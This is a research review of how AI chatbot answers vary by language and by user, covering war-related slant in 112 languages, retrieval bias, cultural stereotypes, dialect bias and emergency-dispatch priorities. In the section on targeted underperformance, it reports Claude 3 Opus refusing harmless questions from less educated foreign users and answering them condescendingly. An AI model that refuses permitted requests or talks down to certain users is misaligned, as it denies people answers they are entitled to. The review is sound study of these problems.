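Their results even contain some evidence for the influence of training text. When they switched the scenarios from English to Chinese, all seven models moved towards China before post-training, by between 0.06 and 0.81. After post-training, only five did, and the average shift was not significantly larger than before. So post-training may determine much of a model's general preference between countries, but some of the difference between languages exists before post-training.

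Mistral 7B, a French model, showed the most striking language effect in the study, scoring −1.46 for France when asked in English and +0.45 when asked in French. This effect is also one of the least certain, because in English the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. The English score is therefore based on a small part of what the model might have written.

### When the chatbot searches in one language

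Retrieval can make answers differ by language even if the model has no slant of its own. A common type of search system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Ideally, a Hindi article and its English translation would get nearly the same numbers, but in practice the numbers also depend on the language.

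In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) measured this with an invented festival and an invented war, which the models could not have learned about in training. They wrote two conflicting accounts of each and translated them into English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Across eight search models, 68% of the top ten results were in the language of the question. If language had made no difference, the figure would have been about 20%.

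The researchers then skipped the search and gave language models both accounts, each in a different language. The answers drew on the document in the language of the question 42% of the time and on the other document 29.58% of the time. Only 8.55% used both. (Some questions were about details that appeared in only one account, so even a perfect system would not have used both every time.)

The models' preference for documents in the user's language depended on the question. When the two documents contradicted each other on a fact, the models followed the one in the user's language 35% of the time and the other 12%. When the question was about a detail that only one document contained, they used the two languages almost equally. A user could therefore get the account in the other language by asking about a detail found only there, but they would have to know about that detail already. When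 neither document was in the user's language, the models relied on English documents most and Arabic ones least.

These were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found that newer models also tend not to mention when sources disagree. They inserted two conflicting sentences into collections of news articles. For example, an English article named one man as the original singer of an invented band, and a Chinese article named another. They asked 12 models for the singer's name, then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again.

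The models nearly always gave one name without mentioning the other. GPT-5.2 gave both in 13 of 2,400 trials with long collections and in none of the trials with short ones. The prompt asked for only the full name, which discouraged a longer answer, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts without that instruction. The researchers also used the models' lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped.

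Several models favoured names from articles in the language of the question, and most avoided names from Russian articles. They could find the same information when all the articles were in Russian, so poor comprehension doesn't explain why they avoided those names. The amount of training text doesn't explain the preferences either, because the models often chose Turkish over English.

Östling and Kurfalı's estimate that language decided fewer than 10% of the choices seems to be a miscalculation. They divide by 1,200 comparisons for each pair of languages, but the design they describe gives 120. With the longest collections of articles, the most extreme case was GPT-5-mini choosing between English and Russian, where language decided 97 comparisons, about 80% of 120, and 93 of those favoured English. Some tests with shorter collections gave somewhat higher counts.

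Sometimes the chatbot doesn't search the web. In August 2026 the research group Gazzetta and the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh asked chatbots about Iranian politics, mostly in Persian. According to Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, Gemini searched for 21% of the Persian questions and 54% of the English ones. The English figure is based on only 12 questions, each asked twice, but if the gap is really this large, Persian speakers often get answers from training text alone when English speakers get current sources. The chatbots mostly don't tell users whether they searched.

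The Persian results also show that answers in a language don't always favour the government of the country where people speak it. When Gazzetta made seven models use the same search index, 31% to 33% of each model's citations were to media funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda. Sources linked to Iran, including its licensed domestic press, made up less than 16%. Only 7.6% of all the answers in the study followed the Iranian state's version of events, and most of those were to questions that already used the state's vocabulary. A user who asks in Persian may therefore get a slant from foreign governments.

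### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Most of this research compares a handful of languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested 112, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models rated how much they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements came in pairs. In one pair, the first statement blames NATO expansion for the invasion and the second blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated each statement ten times in every language, for a total of 67,200 ratings.

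Chupilkin then calculated a balance for each language:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance runs from −100 to +100, and a negative number means more agreement with Ukraine's side. It was negative in every language, but by very different amounts.

| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
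| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

Chupilkin also scored each country by averaging the balances of its official languages. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), to give Ukraine less support in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries), and to give it less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donor countries). All three models showed these patterns.

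The results fit the idea that models absorb the views common in each language, but Chupilkin did not trace any of the differences to particular texts. The results also don't show which languages get the slanted answers, because the labels "pro-Russian" and "pro-Ukrainian" indicate which side a statement supports, not whether it is true. The answers in Ukrainian could be closer to the facts than those in Russian, or further from them.

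### Could the models simply be misunderstanding the question?

A model that doesn't understand a statement may rate it near the middle of the scale, which would move the balance towards zero. The balance favours Ukraine in every language in Chupilkin's study, so answers in a language the model understands badly would look more favourable to Russia.

Suppose that in English a model rates pro-Russian statements 20 out of 100 on average and pro-Ukrainian ones 70, for a balance of −50. In another language, it gives the same ratings to statements it interprets correctly, but it misinterprets half of each group and rates those 50. The averages become 35 and 60, and the balance becomes −25, which is close to the result for Sango. A bad translation would have the same effect, and Chupilkin checked the translations only automatically.

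The comprehension problem could explain much of the Russia-leaning end of the ranking. The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning score, −38.25. Since this is the average for its two official languages, French and Sango, French must have a balance of about −49. The average for all countries is −47.92, so French alone would put the country in the middle of the ranking, and it ranks first only because of Sango. The next countries include the Maldives and Laos, whose languages are also relatively rare in training text. Chupilkin notes that several of the countries at this end have military ties with Russia, but the comprehension problem would put some of them there even without those ties.

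Weak comprehension can't explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, though. There is much less Ukrainian text online than Russian, so weak comprehension should pull the Ukrainian balance closer to zero, but the Russian balance is the closer of the two. Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian are also small languages, yet their scores are among the most favourable to Ukraine. And Mandarin's score is less favourable to Ukraine than Swedish's, even though Mandarin has an enormous amount of text.

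Chupilkin reports no control to show how much of the Sango result reflects the models' views on the war. Researchers could run one by having the models rate obviously true and obviously false statements about neutral subjects in the same 112 languages. If the gap between true and false shrank in Sango as much as the gap between the two sides of the war, the Sango result would not require any difference in the models' views on the war.

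Other studies have tested the effect of translation more directly, though in languages with much more text than Sango. *Clash of Languages* swapped words for near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" for "regarding", to imitate the choices a different translator might make. These swaps moved the neutral passages by 0.163 units on average, while changing the language moved them by 0.284. So word choice matters a good deal, but a different translation would have to change the text more than these swaps did to explain the whole effect of language.

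Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the Political Compass quiz in English, Spanish and French, then repeated it with new translations. The models' positions still differed between languages, but the size of individual shifts changed, and a few reversed direction. It is therefore safer to claim that answers differ by language than to claim how far a given model moves in a given language.

### Why some studies find almost no difference

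Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found "only marginal differences" between languages when they tested four models in English, Russian, French and Chinese. They described 109 historical events to the models, along with how two of the countries involved saw each one. The models could choose either country's account, or judge both equally correct or both wrong.

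Some of the differences in the paper's tables are more than marginal. On the 14 events involving the US and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 11 times in English and 8 times in Chinese. Qwen 2.5 shifted the other way, from 4 times in English to 7 in Chinese. With so few events, these shifts could be due to chance. Averaging over the models also hides shifts in opposite directions, because they cancel out. The results neither establish nor rule out a language effect.

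The method also limits the effect language can have, because both national accounts were in the prompt. A model could judge those accounts directly and rely less on what it had learned in each language. In the studies by Waight and colleagues, the models had to supply the account themselves. This suggests that a user who pastes in two articles and asks for a verdict may see a smaller language difference than one who asks an open question, but none of these studies tested both on the same events.

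Another negative result is easier to reconcile with the other findings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe work by Weeber and colleagues, who gave six models 239 policy statements in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian and found very few significant differences between the languages. These languages all have plenty of training text, and none is spoken mainly in a country with a tightly controlled press. If press control causes much of the difference between languages, the difference should be smallest among languages like these.

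The choice of languages can't be the whole explanation, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues found differences between English, Spanish and French. When they compared the models two at a time, switching from English to one of the other languages reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs, depending on the language and on whether the questions were economic or social. Some of those pairs were nearly tied in English, so a small shift was enough to reverse them. The two teams also used different questionnaires.

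The effect of language also varies by topic. In *Clash of Languages*, language explained 11.4% of the total variation in answers about democracy but only 2.8% in answers about renewable energy. The researchers expected language to have a larger effect on questions of values than on technical ones, but the difference between the two types was not significant, so it is hard to predict which topics will be affected.

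Differences between models explain less of the disagreement. All 11 models in that study showed a language effect, but it was more than twice as large in Solar Pro 3, from the South Korean company Upstage, as in Gemini 3 Flash. The effect also appears in models older than those Salnikov and colleagues used and in much newer ones.

### Do the answers change what readers believe?

All of these studies measured the models' answers rather than what readers believed. The nine assistants who compared GPT-3.5's answers judged which one was more favourable to China, not whether either answer had changed their minds. Chupilkin leaves the effect on beliefs about the war to future studies with human users.

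Such an experiment would not need bilingual participants. Researchers could ask a chatbot the same question in Chinese and in English, translate both answers into one language, and give each participant one of them at random. Any difference between the two groups' beliefs afterwards would be due to the answers. Waight and colleagues have already prepared pairs of answers this way for their raters.

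The effect may also depend on who reads the answer. If chatbots tend to repeat the views common in a language, most users of that language will get answers close to what they already think, and their opinions may hardly change. Those answers could still make them less willing to change their minds later, which a survey taken right after reading would miss. A larger immediate shift is more likely among readers who disagree with the common view or know nothing about the subject.

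## What do the answers say about cultures and groups the user does not know?

An answer about a foreign wedding or an unfamiliar dialect can mislead even when the topic isn't political. It may repeat a stereotype, describe one group as if it were the whole country, leave out something locals would expect, or treat a Western custom as universal. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because the individual facts are often correct.

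### How answers misrepresent a culture

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) had six models write 540 stories set in Indian cities, towns and villages, and asked 108 people from those places to mark any faults. They found faults in 88% of the stories. That figure includes grammar and logic errors, which were especially common in the stories written in Indian languages. In the English stories, cultural inaccuracies were the most frequent fault, at 0.8 per story.

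Stereotypes are harder to pin down than inaccuracies. In an earlier round of the study, a story called filter coffee a staple of every South Indian household, but a participant said that many people there prefer tea. In a story set in Amritsar, one meal included two of the region's best-known dishes, which people rarely eat together. The coffee and the dishes are real, so a reader who looked them up would not discover the problem.

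In other answers, one group stands for a whole country. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined generated stories about rituals in four Indian states and found that they overrepresented Hindus in all four. Stories about death in Odisha, for example, were full of cremation, ashes and the Ganges. Asking for more diversity reduced the imbalance in Odisha, though Muslims gained little, and Hindus remained overrepresented in the other three states. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) describes a related error, "Pan-African Generalisation", in which a stereotype about Africa replaces a specific practice of the Igbo people of Nigeria.

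Omissions may show up only across many answers. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), a paper on generated images, a Sri Lankan participant noticed that none of the pictures of the country showed a beach, although it is an island. Post offices and railway stations were missing too. No single picture has to include a beach, so someone who sees only one picture has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

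Western assumptions can lead a model to give bad advice. An Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." This is taarof, a system of ritual politeness, and the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 450 social situations. No model responded appropriately more than 42% of the time when taarof was expected, but the models did so 76% to 93% of the time when directness was better.

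Models sometimes make these mistakes even when they have the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek V3 scored 37% on the taarof situations when asked in English and 69% when asked in Persian. A traveller who knows no Persian has to ask in English and gets the worse advice. Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors in the models' stories into quiz questions, and the models answered 77% of the English ones correctly. So a model can do well on a test of cultural knowledge and still write a misleading story.

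### Countries that look too much alike

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 between estimates and ratings.

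The models did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. This is unfortunate for travellers, who probably already suspect that kissing in public might cause offence but are less likely to suspect that reading a newspaper might.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the US came second. The models defaulted to their own picture of America, but their ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness.

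In a 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, Tao and colleagues compared models' answers about broad cultural values with national surveys. Their results suggested that the models were less accurate for poorer and non-English-speaking populations. Eriksson and colleagues also found larger errors for less developed societies, but most of that gap disappeared after they accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

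Using the local language helps only partly. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) cites earlier research in which models trained and tested in Arabic still had a Western bias. In the 2026 study, prompts in local languages recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. None of the four models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

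Local details can hide how similar generated stories are. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) trained a classifier to guess which nationality a generated story was about. The classifier did much worse when culturally specific words were masked, so much of the difference between the stories seems to lie in those words. Masking might also make human stories harder to classify, but a reader who doesn't know a country could easily think a story is local because it includes a few local names and dishes.

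### What an insider notices

*JuICE* (2026) describes a model-written story set in Indonesia that uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. In another story, a character in Bangladesh sits in a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall.

In that study, 44 native speakers from the US, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 responses, as did two leading models. Errors of connotation, tone or missing context, rather than of fact or grammar, made up 46.5% of the errors marked by the people, 39.1% of those marked by Gemini and 24.0% of those marked by GPT. In a further test, no model caught more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. A user who asks a second chatbot to check a cultural answer would probably miss many of the problems a local would see.

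Insiders can't always explain what is wrong. Participants in the image study sometimes said only that a picture had a certain "vibe", which gives an outsider nothing to look up. They also predicted that outsiders would mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, though the study did not test this. Insiders also don't always agree with each other. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional dress as typical, while another objected that every picture showed the same kind of woman.

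Models may write about a group the way outsiders do. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray* (2024) compared models' answers in the voice of various groups with answers from real members and from outsiders imitating those members. For several groups, including people with impaired vision, the models' answers were more like the imitations. The paper suggests that outsiders write much of the text about such groups. If so, an answer may sound authentic to outsiders because it matches what they already imagine.

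### Insiders and outsiders compared

Few studies give insiders and outsiders the same material, and the ones that do are small. Gohari Sadr and colleagues asked 33 people to respond to 30 of their situations. Where taarof was expected, native Persian speakers responded appropriately 81.8% of the time, heritage speakers 60.0% and non-Iranians 42.3%. The non-Iranians did about as well as the best models. Participants wrote their own replies rather than judging a chatbot's, but someone who would accept the free taxi ride is unlikely to object when a chatbot recommends accepting it.

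General politeness is a poor guide to whether a reply meets a particular culture's expectations. A program that rates politeness classified 84.5% of one model's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations.

In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) took ten real South African news articles and had GPT-4o write a false version of each. They asked 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries to rate all 20 from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The South Africans rated the real articles more accurately than the other group did, but the fakes less accurately.

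The South Africans trusted both the real and the fake articles more than the other participants did, as Schlippe and colleagues also note, and neither group could tell real from fake. Converted back into average ratings, the reported errors show that the South Africans gave the real articles 3.41 and the fakes 3.49, while the others gave them 2.92 and 3.19. The errors therefore don't show that local knowledge helped with the real articles and hurt with the fakes. The South Africans relied more on what they knew and the others more on grammar and structure, but local knowledge may be little help in judging an invented claim about a police commissioner's motives. The fakes were also deliberate falsehoods, so the result is little evidence of whether people spot stereotypes about their own culture.

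A chatbot may still be a better guide than another outsider. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that people predicted the judgements of the opposite sex less accurately than those of their own, especially when women predicted men's, while a model's accuracy stayed fairly stable. The same may not hold between cultures, but a user who can't ask an insider has to choose among imperfect sources.

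### Judgements about how people speak

Models also judge people by their dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could describe African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, yet judge them negatively when only the dialect of a text suggested their race. The gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. That training may have taught the models to avoid open prejudice without removing the underlying associations.

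Language models still stereotype people by dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the US, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional than texts in standard American English, and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers as less employable, although the difference was not statistically significant for five models.

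Some newer results differ from those of 2024. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, contrary to earlier work. The bias also grew when a model compared two texts directly, as it might when ranking job applicants. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that most models stereotyped speakers of a Dutch youth variety, but Qwen3-30B showed the opposite tendency on five of six attributes.

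Stereotyped text can be friendly in tone, so a reader who checks only for hostility can miss it. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models wrote in African American English, the content was stereotyped but more positive in tone than text from real speakers. Separate experiments with users are needed to show whether people adopt a model's judgements about others.

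### Do stereotypes fade in translation?

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave ten small open models 362 English test items and machine translations of them into seven other languages. Each item has a stereotyped continuation and one that goes against the stereotype. In one, a nurse finishes a night shift and the next sentence begins with either "she" or "he". The score compares how likely the model finds the two:

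stereotype score = likelihood of stereotyped version / (likelihood of stereotyped version + likelihood of opposite version)

Here the likelihood is an average per piece of text. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the stereotype. The average score was 0.536 in English, and every model scored lower in every other language. The stereotyped version had the higher likelihood on 63% of items in English and 51% in Swahili. An auditor who looked only at these averages might conclude that the models are fairer in Swahili.

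Kumar argues that a more neutral average doesn't show that a model is less biased. Suppose a model scores 0.7 and 0.6 on two English items, and 0.3 and 0.7 on their translations. The average falls from 0.65 to a neutral 0.5, although the model still has a clear preference on both items. The study found a similar pattern. Among pairs where a model favoured the stereotype in English, the preference reversed after translation in 23% and disappeared in 32%. On average, individual scores in the other languages were about as far from neutral as those in English.

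Changing the wording can also change a score, so Kumar reworded the English items for comparison. Rewording reversed 15% of the stereotyped preferences and removed 16%, a smaller effect than translation had. Translation into Hindi, Korean and Swahili lowered the average clearly more than rewording did, but translation into Spanish did not. Bad translations don't explain the drop, because it was nearly as large among the translations that another model rated fully faithful.

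The models' stereotypes might differ between languages, or a translated sentence might no longer express the same stereotype, and Kumar can't tell which. Almost all the items were first written in English, so a model could score well in Hindi while repeating caste prejudices that the test doesn't cover. The scores measure which sentence a model rates as more likely, and this may not match the answers it gives users.

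### The same emergency call in two languages

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested a decision with more direct consequences. They gave 11 models transcripts of emergency calls in English and Mandarin and asked them to assign each call one of five priority levels. Each call came in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether a person was a man or a woman. They measured bias as the average difference in priority level between the two versions, ignoring its direction.

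For gender, it was 0.079 levels in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, about twice as large. For race, it was about twice as large in English, at 0.109 compared with 0.055 in Mandarin. The overall averages, which also include religious appearance, were almost equal, at 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin, so they don't show either difference.

The details mattered only when the right priority was unclear. For stabbings, hostage situations and other violence in progress, the models gave nearly the same priority level whoever was involved. When someone reported being followed home at night, the models rated the call as 0.27 levels more urgent in English and 0.37 in Mandarin if the victim was a woman. For a break-in in which only underwear was stolen, they rated a woman's call as 0.17 levels more urgent in Mandarin, but the victim's gender made no significant difference in English.

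Some effects did not match the obvious stereotype. In English, describing the man who followed the caller home as Black lowered the priority by an average of 0.22 levels. A Muslim name or Islamic dress raised the priority when someone left a bag in the subway but lowered it when someone loitered near a monument.

The doubling for gender comes from only three kinds of call, because the other two gender scenarios were violent and showed almost no bias. The Mandarin versions also used Chinese places and institutions, and the researchers varied the greetings and closing phrases but not the description of the incident. Without a comparison like Kumar's reworded items, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the language itself. It is also debatable whether a woman followed at night should get the same priority as a man, though the instructions told the models to consider only the incident.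 A dispatcher would see only one version of the call and so would have nothing to compare it with.

### Writing suggestions for Indians and Americans

The participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues wrote about their own lives, so they could easily have spotted a bad suggestion. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short texts in English, one each about their favourite food, festival and celebrity, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested to the Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

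The model wrote about 53% of the text in the Indians' assisted essays and 42% in the Americans'. Average similarity between the two groups' essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale that ends at 1. That could simply mean that both groups used the same phrases from the model, so the researchers also compared assisted writers in each country with unassisted writers in the other. The Indians moved towards the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans towards the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, so there is only modest evidence that the influence was mainly from American style to Indian writers.

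A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions, but for 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Emails asking for leave contain few references to food or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned. Grammar correction doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

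The essays about Diwali show the kind of detail that is lost when people write with AI suggestions. One Indian who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about sweets, gifts, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second essay is false, but much of it would also describe Christmas. A foreigner who uses such an essay to check a chatbot's account of Diwali may be comparing the account with words that also came from the chatbot, even though an Indian is named as the author.

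The suggestions may also have changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 who wrote without them did. The share of Indians who chose an Indian celebrity was 44% with suggestions and 54% without. The researchers consider these numbers too small to support firm conclusions.

Participants were randomly assigned to write with or without suggestions, so the experiment is good evidence that the suggestions changed the texts. It doesn't show that anyone came to like sushi or think differently about Diwali. Some participants may have accepted a phrase to save time, since the assisted Indians finished 35% faster. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, but only once, after writing, and the researchers used it to confirm that the two countries differed. Comparing the questionnaire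 answers of assisted and unassisted Indians could reveal an immediate effect on values, but with 60 people it would detect only a fairly large one. Researchers could test whether the influence lasts by asking the same people to write about another festival a few weeks later, without suggestions.

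## Do people who cannot check get worse answers?

An expert can notice a weak answer and ask again. People who can't check may get weaker answers to begin with, for three reasons. The model may be less capable in their language. It may infer who they are, from their writing or from what they say about themselves, and answer differently. Or its safety training may lead it to refuse requests from some people, or in some languages, more often. Whatever the cause, the user sees only a poor answer or no answer.

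### The same question from different people

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short self-descriptions before multiple-choice questions to see whether the answers changed. The first set described Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston; Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English; Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei, from a Russian village, who has little schooling and little English. A second set kept the wording and hobbies nearly identical and varied only education and country. A third used anonymised biographies of real PhD students in the US, Iran and China.

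The researchers used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B answered them with each user description and with none. On TruthfulQA, all three did significantly worse for the less educated users and the non-native speakers than with no description. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model got right with the nearly identical descriptions.

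| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 4 points when the user was described as a less educated American and 26 points when the user was described as a less educated Iranian. Refusals count as failures, so part of the loss comes from withheld answers. Llama's score fell with every description, and it was lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself may have lowered the score. GPT-4's score hardly changed with these users, but it fell 2 to 3 points with another set of less educated users, by about as much for Americans as for Iranians and Chinese.

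Country mattered much less for educated users. With the PhD students' biographies, GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no significant differences between countries. Claude did a few points worse for the Iranian students. On TruthfulQA, it did better for the Chinese students than with no biography, and it scored about 2 points lower for women than for men, although only the names differed.

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users. It refused 3.0% from less educated Americans, 3.8% from highly educated foreigners and 3.6% when the user wasn't described, so neither trait raised refusals much by itself. The other two models refused less than 2% for every group. When the user wasn't described, Claude answered "nuclear" to a question about which bombs release much more of their energy as heat than conventional ones. It told Alexei that it wasn't comfortable discussing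 explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It also declined to say when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users and under 1% of the other models' refusals.

Some of these replies may be role-play rather than condescension. Asked about investing, Claude wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters," speaking as Alexei rather than to him. The prompt gave the description and then the question, so Claude may have taken the description as a part to play and answered as a villager who knows nothing about investing. Role-play can't explain every case, because other replies address Alexei by name or steer him to another subject. But the study doesn't separate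 the two kinds of reply, so it may overstate how badly Claude treated real users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented descriptions may be caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. They see a closer parallel in memory features, which store personal details from earlier conversations.

### Do newer models still do this?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024. Research on newer models covers parts of the same question.

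Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation: Measuring the Effect of Non-Native English*, tested the effect of how users write rather than how they describe themselves. They took real Chinese requests for help with writing tasks and had a model translate each into several English versions of varying fluency. 34 openly available models answered 5,000 of these versions, and another model graded the answers on a five-point scale. They gave the grading model a good translation of the original request so it could judge whether an answer met the user's actual need.

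More fluent requests generally got better answers. The researchers scored each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and spelling, and each extra point came with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Moving from 1 to 4 on the most influential quality would therefore add about 0.4 points, roughly twice the gain from using a model ten times larger. The answers tended to mirror users' weak organisation and vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes.

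This doesn't show that the models treated non-native speakers as less deserving. "Content" includes how fully the request develops its ideas, and any reader would do worse with a vaguer request. Among pairs of requests with similar meaning, better spelling still went with better answers, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The tasks involved writing, so the study provides little evidence about factual accuracy.

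Two other results suggest that leading models now react less to a description of the user. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, ten personas changed the accuracy of the leading models by at most 0.8 percentage points, while the small Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average. It isn't clear whether the models took the persona to be the user or themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 refuses harmless requests at one of the lowest rates of any recent model, but the rate could still be high for a small group. None of these tests covers the case where Claude 3 Opus did worst, a less educated foreigner asking factual questions. The large effect seen in 2024 may be gone, but this evidence can't establish that.

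### Health questions in several languages

Leading models answer health questions about equally well in English and Chinese. Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, asked six models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 36 patient questions about a hip disease. Every model had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5 in both languages, and specialists found no unsafe answers. ChatGPT and Claude each made minor safety omissions in 1 English answer and 5 Chinese answers, but that difference could be due to chance. A bigger problem for patients may be that no model wrote simply enough in either language to meet the study's standard for patient leaflets.

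Older models gave similar results. *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, a pilot study, found no significant difference in accuracy between English and Chinese for DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o or Gemini. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports similar accuracy across ten languages in 4,917 cases.

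The results differ for small models in a language they handle poorly. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and the Sahel. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which could make the disease drug-resistant. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for correct to 0 for wrong or unintelligible, with −1 for harmful answers.

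Five models small enough to run on ordinary computers without an internet connection averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading model from Google scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answers. The two small models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the others.

The study has only 128 answers, and some requests to the leading model failed, so that model's scores are based on even fewer. The raters also disagreed about what counts as harmful, and one included garbled replies to emergencies. Depending on how the researchers settled such cases, 38% or 25% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. In English the share was 5%, so the gap is large either way. Some failures were obvious, such as replies in Swahili, but others were wrong answers stated confidently.

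Tests can also exaggerate the gap between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) corrected faulty translations in a test covering 11 languages and a program that misread some answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in French rose from 82.4% to 98.8%, close to its 99.6% in English. But some gaps remained even with the better translations. The small model GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 79.6% in Swahili.

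### When equal scores hide different answers

A model can have about the same overall accuracy in two languages but get different questions right in each. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared models' answers to engineering questions in Persian and English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 percentage points higher in Persian and Grok 4 scored 2.5 points higher in English, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in between. But many answers were right in one language and wrong in the other. A Persian speaker would get about as many right answers overall, but may get a wrong answer to a question the model gets right in English.

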